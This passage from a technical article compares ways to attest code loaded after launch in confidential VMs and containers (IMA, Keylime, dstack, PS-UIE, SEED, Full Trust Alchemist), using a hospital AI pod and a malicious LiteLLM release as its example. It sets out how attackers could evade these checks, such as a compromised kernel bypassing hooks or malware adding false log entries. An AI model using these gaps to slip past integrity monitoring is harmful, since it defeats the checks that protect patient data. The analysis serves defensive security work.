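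The obvious fix is to split the log, but then the verifier loses the order of events. Suppose container A loads a file, container B loads another, and A loads a third, with log-line hashes *a1*, *b1* and *a2*. The shared register ends at

hash(hash(hash(0, *a1*), *b1*), *a2*)

A verifier with only container A's list computes hash(hash(0, *a1*), *a2*), which doesn't match the value in the hardware register. Adding container B's list isn't enough, because neither list shows when *b1* was measured relative to A's files. IMA namespaces, a proposed Linux feature that gives each container a separate list, therefore doesn't update the register for now. Without the register, nothing protects the separate lists from tampering.

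Container-IMA, an earlier research design, gives each container a software register. Whenever any container loads a file, the system combines every container's register with a secret to hide its value, hashes all the results together and extends a hardware register with that hash. A customer can then verify one container without learning what the others loaded. But on a machine with 50 containers, loading one new file requires processing 50 values, which Ferro and colleagues consider too much overhead.

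Their own design builds on IMA namespaces and passes each event from the container's list to its parent's, up to the host's. The host's list then has every event in order, so the separate lists can be linked to the hardware register. The researchers added this to Keylime so that customers see only their own container's entries and those of the software it depends on. They report that verification stays fast regardless of the number of containers.

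Confidential Containers avoids much of the privacy problem by running each pod in its own VM, so the hospital's pod would have one log with no other customer's files in it. A separate list for each container would still help if the pod contained an agent, an inference server and a sandbox, because two containers can have different files at the same path. The research system SEED also measures containers separately.

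All these designs rely on the shared kernel, and *PDRIMA* points out that variants of IMA inherit the kernel's weaknesses. If malware takes over the kernel inside the VM, it can stop IMA from recording anything more, although earlier entries stay in the register. For this reason, some research systems move the measurement outside the guest kernel.

### Hashes that nobody recognises

Even a complete log only identifies the code and doesn't show whether it is malicious. Suppose the hospital's pod had installed LiteLLM at 11:00 on the day of the March attack, under an IMA policy that recorded every Python file. A few minutes later, the hospital would have found the hash of the malicious ".pth" file in the log. It would have had no reason to recognise the hash, because the release was less than an hour old and nobody had reported it. The hash of a harmless file from an equally new release would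 also have been unfamiliar.

If the hospital accepts unknown hashes, it sends patient notes to a pod with malware in it. Rejecting every unknown hash protects it from the attack, but then it has to stop using the pod whenever a harmless package changes. The operator might as well pin the packages, which prevents those changes.

The log is much more useful afterwards. Once investigators had published the malicious files' hashes, the hospital could have searched its saved logs for those hashes to find out whether its pod had loaded the files.

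To check the pod beforehand, the verifier needs a source of accepted hashes. Keylime's policy tool can take them from a file system, an existing list, a Linux distribution's package repositories or another IMA log. Using another IMA log is convenient but risky, because a log from a compromised machine would add that machine's malware to the accepted list. Keylime advises creating the list in a secure environment, ideally on a computer that is permanently offline.

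For Python packages, an auditor can generate much of the list from approved wheels, which contain hashes for nearly all their files. But Python also saves compiled copies of modules, and by default each copy includes the time the source file last changed, so two pods that install the same package at different times can end up with different compiled files. Newly compiled GPU kernels have a similar problem, and a program the agent just wrote can't be on any list.

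Signatures can replace some of the hashes. Red Hat Enterprise Linux supplies signed files in its packages, and Keylime can accept any file with a valid signature from a trusted key, so the verifier's list doesn't need an update for each release. However, Keylime's guide warns that signatures don't prevent someone from renaming a file or replacing it with an older signed version. Wheels on PyPI don't come with IMA signatures, so an operator would have to add them.

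False alarms from updates are a practical obstacle even for ordinary servers. Ruffin, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, a 2025 case study of Keylime. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Keylime experiments showed unexpected operating-system updates could make attestation fail on machines that nobody had attacked. It says Ruffin and colleagues also identified five weaknesses that could let an attacker avoid detection. Generating the runtime policy dynamically reduced these problems, but the verifier still had to monitor the machines continuously.

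If the operator automatically revokes a pod's keys after a failed check, a false alarm from a routine package update could shut down the hospital's assistant in the middle of a shift. An operator who instead learns to ignore failed checks might miss a real attack.

A read-only image removes most of these false alarms, because updates reach the pod only as a new image. The operator can generate the accepted hashes while building that image and give them to the hospital with its digest. An unknown hash in the log would then almost always come from something the pod downloaded, compiled or wrote after it started.

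## Research systems that measure code loaded after launch

IMA needs a register that neither the host nor the pod's own programs can reset, and Intel and AMD machines differ in how they can provide one. Several recent research systems build on the hardware's features and try to improve on IMA.

### Where a later hash can go

Intel's TDX has one register, MRTD, for the launch measurement and four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, that software in the VM can extend. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, measurements from later in the boot chain go into these four. Boot software typically uses the first three, which leaves RTMR3 for whatever the VM loads afterwards.

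AMD's SEV-SNP has no such registers, but Kulke pointed out that software can add them by using privilege levels inside the VM. SEV-SNP has four levels, VMPL0 to VMPL3, and the processor checks which of them may read, write or execute each page of memory. A small program at VMPL0, the most privileged level, can run a virtual TPM in memory that the Linux kernel, at a less privileged level, can't access. The kernel can extend a register through the virtual TPM but can't set one to an arbitrary value.

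The virtual TPM has to run inside the confidential VM. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) notes that virtual TPMs typically run outside the VM, under the hypervisor's control, where the host could forge their values. To rule this out, the hospital needs a hardware attestation report that contains the virtual TPM's public key and was requested by software at VMPL0.

A simpler option is to hash the current log and put the result in the attestation report's 64-byte field for VM-supplied data. However, software fills in this field afresh for each report, so malware that takes over the program keeping the log can delete its own line, hash the shortened log and get a genuine hardware signature on the result. With a register, the shortened log would not match the register's value.

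*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* combines the two methods so that many pods can share one Intel VM. During VM setup, a program called the agent records its own configuration and public key in RTMR3, then sets an irreversible flag and stops extending the register. When a pod requests evidence, the agent puts a hash of that pod's identity and specification in the report data. In a test with 20 pods, RTMR3 never changed, and a report took about 24 milliseconds. The specification covers images, commands, environment variables and volumes, but a package that the pod downloads later changes neither the register nor the report data.

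### A loader that records each download

To cover that package, the pod needs a loader that records a download before anything can run it:

1. The loader saves the package where no other program can change it.
2. It hashes the package.
3. It adds the name and hash to a log and extends the register.
4. It installs the package.

With this loader, a pod that installed LiteLLM at 10:30 on the day of the March attack would have had a different register value from one that installed it at 11:00.

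The loader itself must be measured, for example as part of the container image. Otherwise, an operator could substitute a loader that records the hash of the clean LiteLLM but installs the malicious one. The register would still match the log and the hardware signature would be genuine, but they would prove only that some program had submitted that hash.

The Confidential Containers document *Runtime Attestation* describes an interface that such a loader could use. A program in the pod sends a short text to the attestation agent at a local address. The agent adds the text to its event log and extends a register, usually RTMR3 on TDX. The operator has to enable the interface in the kernel command line and in Init-Data, and it doesn't work on all confidential hardware.

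The interface accepts arbitrary data (the documentation's example submits the word "test"), so the agent doesn't verify that a hash belongs to the file that ran. Containers in a pod share a network, so any of them can probably reach the local address. A malicious package couldn't remove the line recording its own arrival, but it could add false ones, such as a record of loading a reviewed skill. Once the log contains a hash that the hospital doesn't recognise, the hospital can't rely on the lines after it.

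### dstack's chain of measurements

dstack, a framework for confidential containers, records container images in this way. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, describe the sequence on an Intel machine, in which each component measures the next:

| Component that measures | What it measures | Register |
|---|---|---|
| TDX module | Firmware | MRTD |
| Firmware | VM's hardware configuration | RTMR0 |
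| Firmware | Linux kernel | RTMR1 |
| Initial file system | Root file system | RTMR2 |
| Software in the root file system | Application images and their key service | RTMR3 |

The software in the root file system is the loader, and the container image is what it downloads. The root file system is read-only and contains little beyond basic utilities and the software that runs containers. Anyone can rebuild it from source, so an auditor can check what the loader does.

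dstack also gives the measurements consequences. Its key service runs in separate confidential machines and derives each application's encryption keys. A contract on a blockchain lists the permitted versions of the application by hash, and the key service gives keys only to machines running one of them. If an operator starts an unlisted image, it can run but can't decrypt the application's stored data.

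In this chain, RTMR3 identifies the images but not what a container installs afterwards. Zhou and colleagues consider attacks by malicious dependencies, but the key service would release the keys to any approved image, and a malicious package installed later could read them. To cover these packages, the image would need its own measuring loader, and the key service would have to wait for the loader's record before releasing any keys.

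### PS-UIE and the three ways to make code executable

A loader records only the downloads that pass through it. IMA covers more but depends on the Linux kernel. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) moves the hashing and the decisions out of the kernel on AMD machines. Its monitor runs at VMPL0, and Linux runs at VMPL1.

The monitor checks native code, the machine instructions that the main processor runs directly. Linux gives native code permission to execute through three system calls, and PS-UIE adds a hook to each:

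- `execve` starts a program, together with the small program that links its libraries.
- `mmap` can map a file, such as a shared library, into memory as executable.
- `mprotect` can make memory executable after the process has mapped it without that permission.

The check happens before Linux grants permission:

1. The hook sends the monitor the type of event, the file's role and identity, and the location of its code in memory.
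2. The monitor reads that memory itself and hashes the executable parts.
3. It looks up the event, role and hash in its policy.
4. It logs the result and extends a register in the virtual TPM.
5. Linux grants or refuses permission according to the monitor's answer.

A party the customer trusts signs the policy. Each policy has a version counter, so the host can't reinstall an old one. Before the first policy arrives, the monitor records files without blocking any. The signer inspects this record and ties the policy to the resulting register value, so the monitor rejects the policy if something else has run in the meantime. Once a policy is in place, the monitor can either block unlisted files or keep recording without blocking.

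Mao and Chang assume that the kernel's hooks report accurately. An attacker who controls the kernel could run a file without notifying the monitor, send a harmless file for checking and run another, or ignore a refusal. The separation still protects the policy and the log, so the attacker can't approve malware or erase earlier entries. IMA with a virtual TPM at VMPL0 would also protect the earlier entries. PS-UIE's advantage over IMA is therefore mostly in who controls the hashing and the policy, and PS-UIE doesn't guarantee a complete record after a kernel compromise.

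### What the checks cost

Mao and Chang timed each operation with and without PS-UIE:

| Operation | Enforcement | Enforcement with fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Start a 4 KB program | 1.11 times normal | 1.08 times |
| Start a 1 MB program | 9.19 times | 8.49 times |
| Load one shared library | 1.71–3.29 times | 1.22–1.98 times |
| Load 16 shared libraries | 2.54–2.60 times | 1.30–1.33 times |

Hashing accounts for most of the time needed to start a large program. Even with recording alone, a 1 MB program took 8.50 times as long as normal to start.

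The fast path only speeds up refusals. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact summary of a list that can be used to rule out an item's presence on the list but not to confirm it. Linux can therefore refuse some files without calling the monitor, but every approved file still needs the full check. For a server that loads approved libraries, the figures without the fast path apply.

PyTorch's compiled libraries total hundreds of megabytes, far beyond the sizes in the test, so the hospital's inference server would probably start noticeably more slowly. The delay would occur once each time the server starts, but an agent that launches a new program for every small task would be delayed at every launch.

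### How PS-UIE would treat an AI service

Mao and Chang's results don't include an AI service, so its fit with the hospital's pod is a matter of inference from the design.

PS-UIE would be strictest with compiled libraries for the main processor. If the agent installed the table-handling package from the IMA example, the policy wouldn't list the hash of the package's library, and a monitor that refuses unlisted files by default would block it. The monitor would also block a harmless update until somebody signed a new policy. It would block the stubs that Triton compiles to start its kernels too, unless the operator built them into the image and listed their hashes.

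Code that doesn't come from a file is harder to support. A JIT compiler often writes machine instructions into anonymous memory, which is memory not backed by a file, and then makes it executable. PS-UIE blocks this by default. Node.js, which runs JavaScript tool servers, normally compiles frequently used code in much this way. To run it under that default, the operator would have to turn JIT compilation off, which slows programs and may break some of them.

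Python source, skill instructions and GPU binaries don't need the main processor's execute permission, so they would pass unchecked, and a no-execute mount doesn't block them either.

The monitor would probably also miss GPU code packed inside a shared library, because it hashes only the library's executable parts and compilers usually store GPU code among the library's data. IMA would detect a change there because it hashes the whole file.

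### SEED's separate register for each container

PS-UIE's log covers the whole VM, whereas *SEED* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives each container its own chain of measurements. SEED links the container runtime, which sets up and starts containers, into the kernel so that the kernel can match each process to its container.

When a container runs a file, the kernel hashes the file and can refuse to run it if it isn't on an approved list. The kernel then logs the container, path and hash, and extends the register reserved for that container.

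The registers are in a virtual TPM. Once a second by default, SEED has the TPM sign the registers that have changed and sends them, with the new log lines, to a service the customer controls. The hospital could therefore follow the agent's container separately from vLLM's without having to keep asking for evidence.

Jarkas and colleagues write in places that SEED measures every file operation, but the hooks they name are for starting programs and mapping executable files. If those are the only hooks, SEED would miss Python modules and skill text, as IMA does under a policy limited to executable code.

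The kernel and runtime together take up 22 megabytes, compared with 690 for an ordinary confidential VM. To make them that small, Jarkas and colleagues removed system-call filters, access-control modules such as SELinux, and limits on containers' resources. They argue that a confidential VM almost always has a single tenant, so no hostile process runs inside it. But a malicious package loaded after launch runs as a hostile process inside the hospital's own VM, and SEED leaves fewer barriers between that package and the kernel that measures it.

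### Contradictions in SEED's results

Several of SEED's headline claims conflict with figures or statements elsewhere in the paper:

| Claim | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|
| 22 MB trusted base, over 30 times smaller than 690 MB | The benchmark table gives 23.4 MB, which is 29.5 times smaller |
| Up to 6 times faster on processor-heavy jobs | 173 times faster on an arithmetic test, 2.84 and 1.31 times on two others |
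| At least 95% of native web-server speed | Fastest runtime with NGINX, but 45–51% of the best runtime's speed with Apache |
| Full operating-system functions | Tests of system calls, file copying and process creation failed |
| Virtual TPM more privileged than the kernel | One passage puts both at VMPL0 |

The difference in size is trivial. The arithmetic result is not a credible speed gain, because both systems ran on AMD EPYC processors and other calculations improved far less. More likely, the compiler removed some of the work or the timing was wrong. In the same tests, switching between processes fell from 81,000 loops a second to 2.

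The failed process-creation test is the most worrying result for the hospital, because its agent starts tool servers and scripts as child processes and so may not work under SEED at all. Jarkas and colleagues report good results for AI frameworks, including 20–60% higher throughput than mainstream container runtimes, but those programs rely much less on starting new processes.

The contradiction over privilege levels affects security. The implementation section puts the virtual TPM at VMPL0 and the kernel at VMPL1, which would prevent a compromised kernel from resetting the TPM's registers. If both ran at VMPL0, the processor would not separate them. That section is the most detailed account and probably describes the prototype, but a verifier would need to check the code to confirm it.

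### Full Trust Alchemist and evidence on request

Galanou and colleagues designed Full Trust Alchemist for a VM that several customers share. Each verifier can ask for evidence about its own workload instead of receiving one log for the whole machine.

The system uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel at chosen points, such as when a process opens a file or starts another program. The kernel checks each eBPF program before running it. A recorder collects the results, and a reporter selects and signs the entries relevant to a request. The reporter creates its signing key when the VM starts, and the hardware attestation report contains the matching public key.

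All the eBPF programs are in the VM's measured, read-only file system. One lets only the system's own policy enforcer load or change eBPF programs, and another protects the logs. A verifier can therefore choose among the kinds of events that the developers prepared for, but can't add a new program after launch. If the hospital wanted a record of every skill file that its agent opened, someone would have to write an eBPF program for that before building the VM's image.

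Customers can also ask for the hash of a folder at any time. In a test with 12 files totalling about 92 kilobytes, a signed answer took about 12 milliseconds. The hospital could request the hash of the folder where pip installs packages and check the folder's contents, including the Python files that PS-UIE ignores, against an approved list. But the hash covers only what is in the folder at the time of the request, so it would miss a script that ran and deleted itself ten minutes earlier.

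For these requests, the system puts a hash of the evidence in the hardware report's data field. The hardware signature protects the evidence on its way to the hospital, but it doesn't stop someone who controls the kernel from rewriting the log before the reporter signs it. Because Full Trust Alchemist needs no virtual TPM, it is easier to deploy on existing clouds, but its log depends more heavily on the kernel.

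### The build-pipeline test

Galanou and colleagues tested the recorder on build pipelines, automated jobs that fetch source code and compile it. They ran between 1 and 64 pipelines at once on a confidential VM to build a simple calculator, the encryption library OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. They compared the overhead of IMA and an eBPF program that tracks git downloads.

IMA added 3.4% overhead to the OpenSSL builds with 8 pipelines and 58% with 64. It added about 5.25% to the Linux kernel builds with one pipeline and 62% with 64. The eBPF tracker added a negligible delay in every case. Galanou and colleagues attribute IMA's slowdown to its system-wide scope, which causes contention and redundant logging.

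The earlier test on rented physical servers found no noticeable slowdown when IMA measured one kernel build, and Galanou and colleagues' result for a single build was close to that. The large overhead came from running dozens of builds at once, each opening thousands of small files, which is a much heavier load than the hospital's pod would put on IMA.

The test doesn't show that eBPF can do IMA's job with less overhead, because the eBPF tracker didn't hash the files that the builds used, as IMA did. It only read the text of commands, looked for "git clone" and "git checkout", and recorded the repository's address and the commit. It would miss source code that a script downloaded without starting git, and if a command named a branch instead of a commit, the text alone wouldn't identify the version.

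A similar tracker could still be useful for an agent because it could record each "pip install" or "npx" command the agent runs. The launch evidence can't include commands that the model generates as it works. The hospital would learn which packages the agent had requested and when, but it would need a measuring loader or file hashes to determine what had arrived.

### Trust, coverage and blocking compared

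All four systems rely on the processor and on part of the software inside the VM:

| System | Software that must work correctly | Late code it covers | Records or blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| dstack | Guest system and key service | Container images | Records, and withholds keys from unlisted versions |
| PS-UIE | Monitor, and the kernel's hooks | Native programs and libraries | Either |
| SEED | Kernel with built-in runtime, and virtual TPM | At least native programs and libraries, by container | Records, and can block unlisted files |
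| Full Trust Alchemist | Kernel, recorder, reporter and policy enforcer | Events that its eBPF programs or IMA can record, and folders on request | Records, and blocks access to protected files |

At 11:00 on the day of the LiteLLM attack, dstack's register would have matched the expected image. PS-UIE would have logged the Python interpreter, and so would SEED if its hooks cover only executable files. Full Trust Alchemist could have supplied the malicious file's hash if the hospital had asked for the folder that held it. As described in their papers, none of the four would have blocked the file, unless SEED's approved list also covers Python source.

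A measuring loader would have recorded the package by name and hash before it ran. It could also have blocked the package if the hospital had given it an approved list, much like the digest-checking proxy. But the loader measures only packages that programs install through it. Once the malicious LiteLLM was running, it could have fetched a second script over the network and passed it straight to Python. The loader would not have recorded that script, and PS-UIE's monitor would have had no new native code to check.
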